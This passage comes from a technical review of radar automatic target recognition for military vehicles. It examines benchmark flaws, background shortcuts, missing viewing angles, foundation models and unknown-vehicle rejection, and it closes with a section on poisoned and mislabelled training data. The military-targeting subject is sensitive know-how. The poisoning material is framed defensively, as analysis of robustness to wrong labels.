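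Muzeau's team tested on all images except 100 per class, so its test set mixed depression angles, while the other two teams trained at 17° and tested at 15°. Muzeau's team also pretrained its network on 199,040 unlabelled radar images, whereas Cr-GAN trained on only the few labelled MSTAR images.

The teams also disagree about data augmentation. Zhai and colleagues rotated and flipped their training images, but Muzeau and colleagues consider rotation unsuitable for radar. The direction of a shadow in a radar image depends on where the radar was, so a rotated copy may show a vehicle lit from a side the radar never used. Wang, Xu and colleagues count their training images before augmentation, so their network trained on more than five versions of each vehicle.

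Results from the plain networks show how much such choices matter. With 8 images each of ten types, Zhai's ResNet-18 reached 58.3%. Muzeau's ResNet-34, a deeper network of the same family, reached only 52.2% with 10 images each of eight types, despite having more images per class and fewer classes. A gain over a plain network within one study is therefore better evidence for a remedy than a high score. Background shortcuts may still inflate both scores in such a comparison, since Shaya got 63.3% on the newer ATRNet-STAR library with the vehicles removed.

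Zhou and colleagues criticize the field for relying on single accuracy figures, which do not show whether a method is stable or works under other conditions.

### How much depends on the draw

The smaller the training set, the more the result depends on which images the researcher happens to pick. If the training views of a tank come from n random directions around it, the largest gap between neighbouring views averages 360°/n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). For five views this is about 164°, compared with 72° if they were evenly spaced, so some draws may miss the tank's rear while others show it from all sides. With 100 views, the average largest gap is about 19°, and one draw is nearly as good as another.

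Researchers rarely publish the resulting spread in accuracy for their smallest training sets. Zhai and colleagues average three runs and give no spread, and Muzeau and colleagues report single accuracies. Wang, Xu and colleagues report spreads of 0.4 to 3.7 points for 18 methods on the ship data, but with 200 training images per class. The spread is probably larger with 10 images.

Wang, Xu and colleagues say their MSTAR results are based on 20 runs. But with 5 and 10 training images, the accuracy for every vehicle type corresponds to a whole number of test images, such as 124 of 195 BMP-2s. Averages over 20 runs would almost never all do that, so these results may come from a single run. The aircraft results are erratic. Accuracy on the Airbus A320/321 was 99% with 10 training images, 63% with 80 and nearly 100% with 100.

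Variation between runs can easily exceed the difference between two methods. If a method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the average of three independent runs has a standard error of 4/√3, or 2.3 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.3 points. At 8 images per class, Cr-GAN's lead over the next-best generator was 0.11 points.

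Inkawhich (2025), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, used a sounder design in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*. He drew ten random training sets of each size, used the same ten for every model and averaged the results, so no model could outscore another just because it happened to get better training images.

### Learning from unlabelled radar images

Muzeau's network learned from images of SETHI, an airborne radar of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The images contained no military vehicles, and their resolution differed from that of MSTAR. The method works in three steps:

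1. Cut several overlapping pieces out of an unlabelled image and hide parts of some of them.
2. Give one piece to a "teacher" network and the others to a "student" network, each of which turns a piece into a list of numbers. Train the student to match the teacher's list, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.
3. Freeze the student, convert the few labelled MSTAR images into such lists, and give each new image the class of the labelled images whose lists are most similar.

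With ten labelled images per class, this method beat the ResNet-34 trained from scratch by 43.7 points, but only part of this gain came from pretraining on the other radar's images. Muzeau and colleagues ran the same nearest-neighbour comparison without any pretraining, on images compressed with a classical statistical method, and got 70.2%. That is 18 points above the ResNet-34, which leaves about 26 points for what the network learned from SETHI.

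Inkawhich set a harder task, classifying the 40 civilian vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR. He started from DINOv2, a public model pretrained on photographs from the web, and continued its training on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images. For a second version, he added 68,000 unlabelled images from the ATRNet-STAR training set. With ten labelled images per class, DINOv2 without any radar training reached 14.8%, and the second version reached 51.7%.

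The first version, which was not trained on ATRNet-STAR, gained much less. When Inkawhich fine-tuned the models by adding a small number of trainable weights, this version beat the original DINOv2 by 7.3 points at ten images per class but was slightly behind it at 100 or more. Most of the benefit therefore came from unlabelled images of the same vehicles, taken by the same radar. This helps a military that has many radar images of an opponent's vehicles but lacks experts to label them. It does little for vehicles that the military has rarely recorded.

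### Generated images

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, which forces the generator to improve. With only a few real images, the discriminator can memorize them, and the generator then tends to produce copies or blurred pictures.

To make memorizing harder, Cr-GAN also trains the discriminator to encode each real image as a list of numbers from which the generator can rebuild the image. The program then mixes the lists of two images at random, and the generator makes a new image from the mixture. The discriminator should recover the mixed list from this new image. Another loss term penalizes the generator for producing images that look alike.

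Zhai and colleagues generated 5,000 images in this way, pretrained a ResNet-18 on them without labels, and then fine-tuned it on the few real images. Without further radar data, this raised accuracy over the plain ResNet-18 by 14 points with two images per class, 20 with four and 13 with eight.

However, much of it seems to come from the general pipeline. With eight images per class, an older and simpler GAN in the same pipeline reached 68.5% accuracy, and a diffusion model called SiT reached 71.1%, against 71.2% for Cr-GAN. The length of training mattered more than the choice between these generators. Cr-GAN's images led to 64.1% accuracy after 10,000 training steps and 71.2% after 15,000. The team chose 15,000 steps because that gave the best scores, and it reports those same scores as its main result. This probably makes the method look somewhat better than it would on new data.

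Cr-GAN has a clearer advantage on a set of ship images, where it scored 51.6% with eight images per class and the next-best generator scored 45.8%. The SiT model produced only noise there, and another diffusion model mostly reproduced its training images.

It is less clear how much new information the generated images contain. Zhai and colleagues show a generated image of a vehicle from an angle that neither source image had, and argue that the generator keeps such images physically valid. They do not compare it with a real radar image from that angle. A generator trained without images of a tank's rear may produce a plausible but incorrect rear view, which the classifier would then learn.

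### Simulated images and the loss on real data

Simulation avoids this problem by calculating the echoes from a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle, so a developer can produce images from every direction without access to the vehicle. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) did this for the ten MSTAR vehicles in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, using models they found on the internet and did not adjust to match the real vehicles.

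They used two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa. MOCEM searches the vehicle model for shapes that return strong echoes, such as two plates at a right angle, and computes each shape's contribution with a formula. Salsa traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle and the ground, up to five times. Each simulator produced 21,600 images, with a view every half degree at three depression angles. During training, the software randomly varied the resolution, noise, background and position of the target, and deleted some of the brightest points. This made the classifier less likely to rely on details that only a simulator would produce.

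| Training images | Accuracy on real MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM only | 80.6% |
| Salsa only | 86.4% |
| Both simulators | 87.9% |

Shaya's network, trained on real images, reached 99.1% on the same standard test set. Training on simulated images alone therefore lowers the score by about 11 points with both simulators and about 19 with MOCEM alone. These are rough estimates because the networks differ. The choice of simulator changed the score by almost 6 points, even though both simulators started from the same vehicle models and surface materials.

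Many of the remaining errors involve similar vehicles. The classifier mistook 20% of the T-72s for T-62s, and counting both as "main battle tank" raises the overall accuracy to 92.1%. These errors therefore matter less to a user who only needs to know that a tank is present.

Camus and colleagues report similar results, without giving numbers, from a second experiment with different vehicles and a different radar. The people who made the simulated images and trained the classifier never saw the test data. The experiment makes it less likely that years of work on MSTAR had tuned their method to that dataset.

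The usual test for this kind of training is SAMPLE, a public set that pairs real radar images with simulated ones of the same vehicles. In its hardest version, a classifier trains only on the simulated images and is tested on the real ones. Inkawhich found that DINOv2 without radar training sorted these images mainly by whether they were simulated or real, not by vehicle. With a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, it classified only 20.6% correctly. His best result, 89.0%, came from SARATR-X, an earlier radar model, after he retrained all its weights. The same model scored 99.6% on standard MSTAR with real training images, so the loss is again around 10 points, although half of the vehicle types differ between the two sets.

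Some earlier methods reached almost 95% on SAMPLE, but Camus and colleagues consider the test too easy. SAMPLE's makers used detailed records of the real vehicles to match the simulated ones to them, which nobody could do for an opponent's new tank. The images also show each vehicle only from directions between 10° and 80°, leaving out the exact front, side and rear views, which may be the hardest. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), members of the same team tried a slightly less favourable set-up, and accuracy dropped to 66%.

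Another approach is to train a GAN to make simulated images look more real. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), this has also given almost 95%, but training the GAN requires real images, and there may be none for many targets of interest. Camus and colleagues add that such a GAN cannot improve images of vehicle types missing from its training data. They suggest using scarce real images for adjusting the simulator and testing the classifier instead of for training.

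### Noise and phase errors

In the experiments so far, the test images were clear and only the training images were scarce or artificial. To study poor observations, researchers usually take a classifier that works well and degrade the test images in steps. MSTAR has no noisy test set, so they add noise with software. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, lists the usual steps as signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10 decibels. The signal has ten times the power of the noise at 10 decibels, equal power at 0, and a tenth of the power at −10.

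These steps are far from the conditions in the original images. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) puts the additive noise in MSTAR below −30 decibels, or less than a thousandth of the signal, and calls this unrealistic. A score of 99% on standard MSTAR is therefore a poor guide to performance with a weak or distant radar.

*New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* (2021) reports a different test on MSTAR images, in which software replaces a share of the pixels, chosen at random, with random values. One of the methods in the comparison, which looks for visually conspicuous parts of the image, gave these results:

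| Pixels replaced | Accuracy | Change from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.2% | – |
| 5% | 89.2% | −2.9 points |
| 10% | 76.1% | −13.1 points |
| 15% | 55.8% | −20.3 points |

The decline gets steeper with each step. A developer who tested only up to 5% might conclude that the method tolerates noise well and badly overestimate its performance at 15%. The exact numbers apply only to this method and this kind of noise. Random replacement can put bright pixels on dark ground, where they may look like echoes from metal, whereas ordinary receiver noise changes every pixel a little.

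Phase errors arise earlier, when the radar forms the image. To combine the echoes from different points along the flight path, the software needs the distance to the target to within a small fraction of a wavelength. MSTAR's radar had a wavelength of about 3 centimetres. If the recorded position of the aircraft is off by about 8 millimetres in the direction of the target, the calculated round trip is off by half a wavelength, and the echo cancels others that it should reinforce. Errors that vary along the flight path smear each bright point over its neighbours.

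*Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (Majumder, 2024), a briefing by a US government radar researcher, lists phase errors, noise and unusual operating conditions as tests of robustness. It describes a 2020 study, co-authored by Majumder, that altered one dataset's raw radar signals before forming the images and altered MSTAR's finished images directly. Altering the raw signals suits the study of phase errors better, because a single error in the raw data affects many pixels in a regular way that independent pixel noise does not reproduce.

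### Few pixels and hidden parts

The same 2020 survey describes a standard test for coarser images, in which the resolution of the test set worsens from 0.3 to 0.7 metres in steps of 0.1. At 0.7 metres, a seven-metre hull spans 10 resolution cells instead of 23, and the whole vehicle covers less than a fifth as many cells. Small features such as a gun barrel or a hatch may then merge with their surroundings.

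But accuracy depends on more than the number of cells. In the 1-metre-resolution satellite images that Wang, Xu and colleagues used, an Airbus A320 is about 38 cells long, more than a tank in MSTAR, but with 10 training images per class their method did much worse on the airliners than on MSTAR. Airliners resemble each other closely, and the airport scenes are cluttered. The ship images had a resolution of only 5 to 20 metres, so a ship 100 metres long spanned 5 to 20 cells. Low resolution may be one reason 200 training images per class were not enough to recognize general cargo ships, although its effect cannot be separated from that of similar hulls in these images.

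The survey lists occlusion levels in steps from 10% to 50%. The 2023 study trained on the usual clear images and occluded all 3,203 test images, which imitates a system built from good pictures and then used among trees and buildings. Such tests can understate the effect of occlusion if the software hides only the vehicle and leaves the terrain visible. A network can score 73% on MSTAR with no vehicle in the picture, so its accuracy may level off well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Real trees also add their own echoes, which a test that only deletes pixels leaves out.

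### One view or several

Looking again can make up for a poor image as well as remove false alarms. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time on a single view and its errors on different views are independent. With three views, the classifier is right on at least two 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time, so a majority vote cuts the errors roughly in half. With five views, the vote is right 94% of the time.

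In practice, errors from different views are only partly independent. Camus and colleagues note that classification may be very difficult or even impossible from some directions, especially those where a flat surface reflects the radar straight back. A second view from another side can correct such an error. Other errors come from the vehicle itself or from the training images. If the classifier has learned the wrong differences between a T-72 and a T-62, it may make the same mistake from every side, and combining more views will then not correct the vote.

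## Experiments with missing angles, scenes and vehicle types

To measure how gaps in a training library affect accuracy, Shaya removed parts of the images or parts of the library. The study is a single-author preprint. Each result is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. The runs usually agree to within one or two points, so luck in training probably doesn't explain the larger effects. However, all three runs use the same vehicles and places, and the results could differ with others.

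### The ATRNet-STAR library

Most of these experiments use ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues built to replace MSTAR. They flew a drone-mounted radar around vehicles of 40 types (13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles) at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The vehicles stood in a city, at a factory and on sandstone, and 11 of the types also stood in woodland and on bare soil. Buildings hide some of the vehicles from the radar, and echoes from trees overlap those from others.

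The radar used two frequency bands and four polarizations, the combinations of horizontal and vertical waves that it sends and receives. The published total of 194,324 images includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, so Shaya worked with 97,375.

The standard test, SOC-40, uses a random 70% of the images for training and the rest for testing. Other official tests leave one condition out of the training data. Liu and colleagues tried ten networks on these tests, including ConvNeXt, which was pretrained on photographs, and SARATR-X, which was pretrained on unlabelled radar images.

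| What differs between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of the ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarization | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (trained at 15° only) | 43.1% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Side of the vehicle (trained on a 60° sector) | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Scene (trained on sandstone and bare soil) | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

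The standard test is easier than one would expect from its 40 vehicle types. Each view produces four images, one per polarization, with the same vehicle in the same spot. If the split assigned each image independently, with 30% going to the test set, the chance that the other three images from a test image's view also landed there would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. About 97% of test images would have at least one image from the same view in the training set, and a network could do well by recognizing the spot.

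In the sector test, the networks learned from views between 0° and 60° around the vehicle. SARATR-X was right 47% of the time between 300° and 360° but only 12% of the time between 240° and 300°. The left and right sides of a vehicle are nearly mirror images, which probably explains the better result between 300° and 360°.

### Recognition with the vehicle removed

Shaya trained separate networks on different parts of the same images to find out how much of a score comes from the background. In the background-only version, a black square covers the vehicle and its immediate surroundings. The vehicle-only version keeps that area and blacks out the rest. Training and test images are masked the same way, so the black areas are not new to the network at test time.

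| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Position of the black square only | – | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

The square has the same size in every image of a dataset, so it can't reveal how large the vehicle was. But vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are off-centre, and their position might be a clue. The network that saw only the position of the square was right 5.2% of the time, so this clue is weak. (The 90.8% on full images is below the 96.0% of Liu and colleagues because Shaya capped training at 800 images per type.)

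The black square for the 73.3% result on MSTAR is 96 pixels wide in a 128 by 128 image, leaving only a 16-pixel frame visible. A 64-pixel square gives 74.9%, so the class information is spread through the terrain rather than concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network trained from scratch scored 62% with the larger square.

These numbers measure how much a network can learn from the background when it has nothing else to learn from. A network trained on full images might rely on the background less, since the vehicle alone is enough for a high score.

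### Twenty years of warnings about MSTAR

Shaya reports that Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several methods scored well on MSTAR because its training and test images shared the same clutter, the radar term for unwanted echoes from the surroundings. Heiligers and Huizing (2018) found that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles.

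Belloni and colleagues took a classifier trained on full images and blanked out the clutter at test time. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as far as when they blanked out the vehicle instead (27%). This suggests that the classifier used the clutter, though part of the drop may come from the blank areas, which the classifier had never seen in training.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the use of clutter in finished networks more carefully. They divided each MSTAR image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and replaced regions with faint noise. Let v be the network's score for the correct class when it sees only certain regions. The contribution of the clutter is its Shapley value, the average gain in v from revealing the clutter, taken over all six orders in which one can reveal the three regions:

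⅓ [v(clutter) − v(nothing)] + ⅙ [v(clutter, vehicle) − v(vehicle)] + ⅙ [v(clutter, shadow) − v(shadow)] + ⅓ [v(everything) − v(vehicle, shadow)]

Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution across eight networks, and it contributed more than the vehicle in four of them. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a smaller version of the network in Shaya's experiments, had both the highest clutter share and the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%. The network with the lowest clutter share reached 97.2%. The standard test therefore does not penalize reliance on clutter.

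Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. The ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to the clutter's differs between vehicle types, and these differences are similar in the training and test sets. A network can therefore use the ratio to identify the vehicle type. When the team rescaled the clutter so that the ratio varied at random, the clutter's contribution fell. The larger networks still relied on the clutter, apparently because they had memorized the ground's texture.

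### New scenes

A background that helps recognition within one collection can reduce accuracy in another. In the scene-change test, Shaya trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on factory, city and woodland scenes.

| What the network sees | Held-out images from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

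Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, with gains in all three. So the network trained on full images did use the background, and this reduced its accuracy in new scenes. Liu and colleagues had suspected this when they published their own low scores.

Most of the background-only network's 63.3% in the standard test probably comes from the terrain, although the masking may have left part of the vehicle's shadow visible. A van two metres high, seen at a depression angle of 15°, casts a radar shadow 2/tan 15° = 7.5 metres long. At roughly 0.13 metres per pixel, that is more than 50 pixels, while the black square extends only 40 pixels from the vehicle's centre. The tip of the shadow could therefore reveal the vehicle's height. But shadows should be of some use in any scene, and the network was barely better than guessing in the new scenes, although shadows are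 also harder to see among buildings and trees.

However, background shortcuts explain only a small part of the failure. Accuracy fell by 74 points on full images and by 64 points on the vehicle alone. A typical vehicle's bounding box in ATRNet-STAR is 45 by 45 pixels, about a third of the 80-pixel square, so the "vehicle only" images contain a lot of nearby terrain. Buildings and trees also change the echoes from the vehicle itself, which masking cannot undo.

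The city images also show vehicles in 5° steps, while the training scenes use 30° steps, so the network has to recognize vehicles from directions it has not seen. This can't be the main cause, because the factory images also use 30° steps and full-image accuracy on them was only about 2 points higher.

The best official result, 33.6%, came from HDANet, a radar network that also learns to outline the vehicle. In woodland it scored 27.6%, while SARATR-X scored 2.7% and ConvNeXt 4.2%. Shaya's version of ConvNeXt reached 20.0% there, so the training procedure evidently matters a lot, and small differences between networks in this test mean little. Networks that use the phase of the radar signal as well as its strength also did relatively well in new scenes, scoring 26% and 30%, but they did poorly when the depression angle changed.

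### Missing depression angles

In the angle experiment, each network gets the same number of images, 230 per vehicle type, divided equally among one, two or three of the four depression angles. Shaya uses 23 of the 230 images to choose the best version of the network, then tests it at the angles left out. Averaged over all combinations, accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. At the training angles, it was 71% to 89%.

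The results for networks trained at a single angle show how uneven the losses are.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

Accuracy varied widely around the 57% average. It stayed above 70% with a 15° gap between 30° and 45°. But it averaged 39% over all combinations with a test angle of 60° and a library that went up to 45°, which is no better than the average for a 30° gap, so a developer who needs steep views can't rely on the overall average.

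Shaya suggests, without testing it, that shadows and other features change fastest at steep angles. The geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows. For a vehicle two metres high on flat ground, the shadow shrinks from 7.5 metres at 15° to 3.5 at 30°, 2.0 at 45° and 1.2 at 60°, so it changes most at shallow angles. Layover makes the roof appear shifted toward the radar, because its echo arrives before the echo from the ground below it. This shift grows from 0.5 metres to 1.2, 2.0 and 3.5 at the same four angles, so it changes most at steep angles. The middle angles avoid the largest change in either, which may be why they transfer best.

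Training on more angles did not improve accuracy. At a gap of 15°, average accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. The total number of training images was fixed, so adding angles left fewer images at each one. A network tested at 45° scored 71.0% after training on 230 images per type at 30°. When half of those images came from 15° instead, leaving 115 at 30°, accuracy fell to 63.9%. Dividing the images between 30° and 60°, on either side of the test angle, gave 71.3%, almost the same as using 30° alone. Extra angles might help with far more images at every angle, but the experiment doesn't cover that case.

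Adding more images at a single angle also seems to be of limited use when the test angle is far from it. Liu and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt on about three times as many images, all at 15°. It scored 63.2% at 30° and 45.1% at 45°, 9 and 4 points above Shaya's results. At 60° it scored 21.3%, slightly below Shaya's 22.4%. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained differently, but it suggests that a developer should use the next flight to collect images at the missing angle.

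These experiments used full images, so some of the measured loss may come from the terrain in the background, which also looks different from a steeper angle.

### A library with gaps

Real libraries are more likely to lack an angle for a few rare or new vehicles than for every vehicle. To imitate this, Shaya divided the 40 types into four groups of ten. In each round, the ten types in one group had all their training images at one angle, while the other 30 had half at that angle and half at the test angle. Each type lacked training images at the test angle in one round.

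| Training angle of the missing types → test angle | Accuracy if no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types if the other 30 have them | Accuracy on the other 30 types | Missing types' images assigned to the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

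Each missing type has the same 230 training images in both situations, but its accuracy at a gap of 45° falls from 22.4% to 9.0% when the library contains steep views of other vehicles. Shaya's explanation is that the network learns to associate steep views with the only 30 types shown that way in training, so it chooses among those 30 whenever a view is steep.

The errors fit this explanation. The network assigned 89.5% of the missing types' images to the other 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. It classified 9.0% correctly and assigned only 1.5% to another missing type. But the size of the effect depends on the vehicles. Across groups and seeds, accuracy on the missing types at this gap ranged from 2.7% to 13.1%.

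These errors are worse for a user than an answer of "unknown", which would prompt someone to look again or request another image. A report that names a familiar truck gives no reason to do so. Suppose the system sees 100 images of each of the 40 types at 60°. It would label 895 of the 1,000 images of the 10 missing types as one of the other 30. Even if it also labeled all 3,000 remaining images as one of those 30, 23% of the reports naming those types would be of a missing type. A tester who checked only the 30 types with complete data would measure 68.6% accuracy and miss these errors. A US Air Force classifier also failed on a new viewpoint, so the problem is not confined to public datasets.

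Shaya calls these misidentifications confident but did not measure the network's confidence scores. Some of them may have had scores low enough for a threshold to reject.

The proposed remedy is to pass an image to an analyst when its depression angle is far from those the library holds for a candidate vehicle type. The software can compute this gap for each type without a better network, because the radar operator knows the angle of each new image and the developer knows which angles the library holds for each vehicle.

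However, the rule's value depends on which types it checks. Most wrong answers are types with images at exactly the right angle, so their gap is zero. A rule that checked only the classifier's answer would have sent none of those 89.5% to an analyst. If the rule checked all 40 types, the analyst would get every image at 60°, because ten types always have a gap there. A workable version would probably check only the types that could plausibly be in the area, or the few that the classifier ranks highest. With 9% accuracy, though, the true type may not be among those few. Shaya has not tested the rule in any form.

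### Whether radar foundation models help

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks. Shaya found that pretraining on about 180,000 radar images did not make one such model, SARATR-X, rely on the vehicle. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on the standard ATRNet-STAR test, 5.9 and 4.2 points more than ConvNeXt. On full images the two networks scored within half a point of each other, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

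In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on full images and 26.1% on the vehicle alone, both lower than ConvNeXt's scores. Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X slightly ahead of ConvNeXt in the same test, so it is unclear which model performs better. Neither result suggests that this kind of pretraining solves the problem.

SARATR-X's pretraining may be responsible. The model is trained to predict features of hidden parts of images, and most of a radar image is terrain, so it may learn a lot about terrain texture. Shaya offers this only as a possibility. The experiment covers one foundation model with one training recipe, and it enlarged the images from 128 to 224 pixels to suit the model. Overfitting could also contribute. *SARATR-X* (2024) warns that long pretraining on radar collections of this size can cause it, and that noise and low resolution make it worse.

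Newer models score much higher. For *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) took DINOv2, the public model trained on photographs, and continued its training on 367,285 radar images. As in Muzeau and colleagues' method, a student network learns to match a teacher network, but here the student also sees copies of the images with altered brightness and added speckle. Wu, Huang and colleagues compare the resulting model with Inkawhich's radar version of DINOv2.

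| What differs between training and test | SARATR-X | Inkawhich's model | XuanJian-DINOSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 19.5% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Depression angle | 39.9% | 63.8% | 71.3% |
| Side of the vehicle | 26.4% | 66.0% | 77.2% |

The pretraining images seem to include many of the test images, so these scores may not show that the model can handle places it has never encountered, which would be a large advance. Wu and colleagues state that they excluded test images, but their list of pretraining data contains all 68,091 training images from the standard ATRNet-STAR split, and the total of 367,285 is correct only if all of them are counted. The standard split and the scene-change test divide the same 97,375 images differently. Only 29,284 of these images are outside the pretraining set, but the scene-change test has 77,791, so at least 48,507 of its images, or 62%, must have been in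 the pretraining data.

The model saw these images without labels, so it could not memorize the answers, but it could still adapt to the factory, the city and the vehicles as they appear in them. Inkawhich also trained one version of his model on unlabelled images from the same split. If the comparison uses that version, his scores have the same weakness.

The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well recognition would work in an area that the military has never recorded. Even with this advantage, XuanJian-DINOSAR got only 35% right in woodland, and its score fell from 80% at a depression angle of 30° to 60% at 60°.

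Wu and colleagues list the successor to SARATR-X at up to 98.4% on a test that combines the 40 civilian types with the ten from MSTAR, up from 85.2% for the original. According to *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), the new model learns to predict structural features at several scales, chosen because speckle disturbs them little. Terrain has structure too, and scores on the standard tests don't show whether the new model relies on terrain less than the original did. Showing that would require a masking control.

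### Rejecting unknown vehicles

A vehicle type that is missing from the library is a harder problem, because a record of angles cannot reveal it. An ordinary classifier has to label it as one of the known types. The network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the scores.

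Suppose a familiar tank gets raw scores of 9 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 2 for "car". The softmax then gives "tank" a probability of 99.8%. An unknown vehicle that resembles none of the three might get 1, −2 and −2. Its "tank" score is far lower than the familiar tank's, but the softmax still gives "tank" a probability of 91%.

Open-set recognition means classifying known objects correctly while rejecting unknown ones. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes several approaches. The simplest rejects an image if its highest probability is below a threshold. This assumes that unknown objects get low probabilities, and the example above shows how that can fail. Another method measures how far the network's activations just before the final scores are from those typical of the predicted class. It then uses extreme-value statistics, which describe unusually large values,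 to judge whether the distance is too great. A third tries to rebuild the image from examples of each class and uses the reconstruction error to decide whether to reject it.

All of these methods need enough images of the known vehicles to define what is normal. If a developer has 20 images for setting the threshold and wants to wrongly reject at most 5% of real T-72s, a single image determines where the threshold falls. A new viewing angle also makes a known vehicle look unusual, so a system that rejects unfamiliar images may reject many known vehicles along with the unknown ones.

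Unknown vehicles that resemble a known type are especially difficult. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, point out that a classifier can accept such objects with high confidence, so a simple confidence threshold fails to reject them. Their method checks whether there is enough evidence for the class the classifier chose. It combines how well the image fits that class with a measure of what the known classes leave unexplained. It sets the balance between the two without any examples of unknown objects, which suits military use because pictures of new unknown vehicles are not available in advance.

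With all the compared methods set to reject the same share of known objects, the new method accepted substantially fewer unknown objects with high confidence. But Chen and colleagues tested it on photographs, including sets of birds and aircraft, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform on similar tanks in radar images.

The radar experiments in this section provide less evidence. Liu and colleagues write that recognition systems need to detect anomalies, but in all seven of their official test settings, the classifier has been trained on every vehicle type in the test. Shaya's experiment with missing types comes closest to testing unfamiliar types, although the network had been trained on them from another angle and could not reject an image. It shows how often such a network misidentifies vehicles, but not how many of those errors a rejection method would catch.

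A useful radar test would have to report how often a method rejects known vehicles and how often it accepts unknown ones. For example, if 50 of 1,000 vehicles are unknown, a method that rejects 80% of unknown vehicles and 5% of known ones would reject 40 unknown vehicles and about 48 known ones. More than half of the images it sends to an analyst would therefore show known vehicles, and it would misidentify the other ten unknown vehicles as known types.

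## Experiments that poison the training data

The experiments so far used correct labels and images that nobody had tampered with. An adversary can mislabel images or alter the pixels of correctly labelled ones, and can use both methods to plant a backdoor.

Labels can also be wrong by accident, particularly in radar, where even an expert may struggle to tell two vehicles apart. The damage these accidental errors do is a useful baseline for judging the effect of deliberate mislabeling.

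### Wrong labels by accident

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, changed some of the labels on the 2,747 training images of a standard MSTAR test. In one version, they spread the errors evenly over the other nine vehicle types. In the other, a vehicle could only get the name of one similar type, as when a T-72 becomes a T-62. The test labels stayed correct. An ordinary network reached these accuracies:

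| Labels changed | Errors spread over all types | Errors between similar types |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.4% | 94.5% |
| 30% | – | 84.8% |
| 40% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| 50% | – | 71.5% |
| 60% | 54.9% | – |
| 80% | 29.1% | – |

The tables have no result for training with correct labels, but Shaya's network reached 99.1% accuracy on a similar test. By that rough comparison, about 550 randomly wrong labels (20%) lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points.

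In principle, a learner could recover from many more random errors. When 40% of the labels are wrong, 60% of the T-72 images still have the right label, and about 4% have each of the other nine. Even when 80% are wrong, the right label is about twice as common as any other. An ordinary network does worse than this suggests because it eventually memorizes the individual wrong labels.

Labeling errors between similar types should be harder to recover from, because a type's wrong labels all name the same other type. If every type had lost half its labels this way, no method could tell which of the two names was right, and accuracy should have been near 50%. The 71.5% in the table suggests that only some of the ten types had their labels changed, which would also explain why accuracy fell so little at 20%.

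Fu and colleagues use the fact that networks learn correctly labelled images sooner than mislabelled ones. Their method trains two networks together:

1. After a short warm-up, each network calculates its error on every training image.
2. For each vehicle type, the software fits two bell curves to these errors, one for images that seem correctly labelled and one for the rest.
3. An image keeps its label if it has at least a 60% probability of belonging to the low-error group. Otherwise the software discards the label and substitutes the two networks' joint guess.
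4. Each network trains on the images as the other one sorted them, so that it does not simply reinforce its own mistakes.

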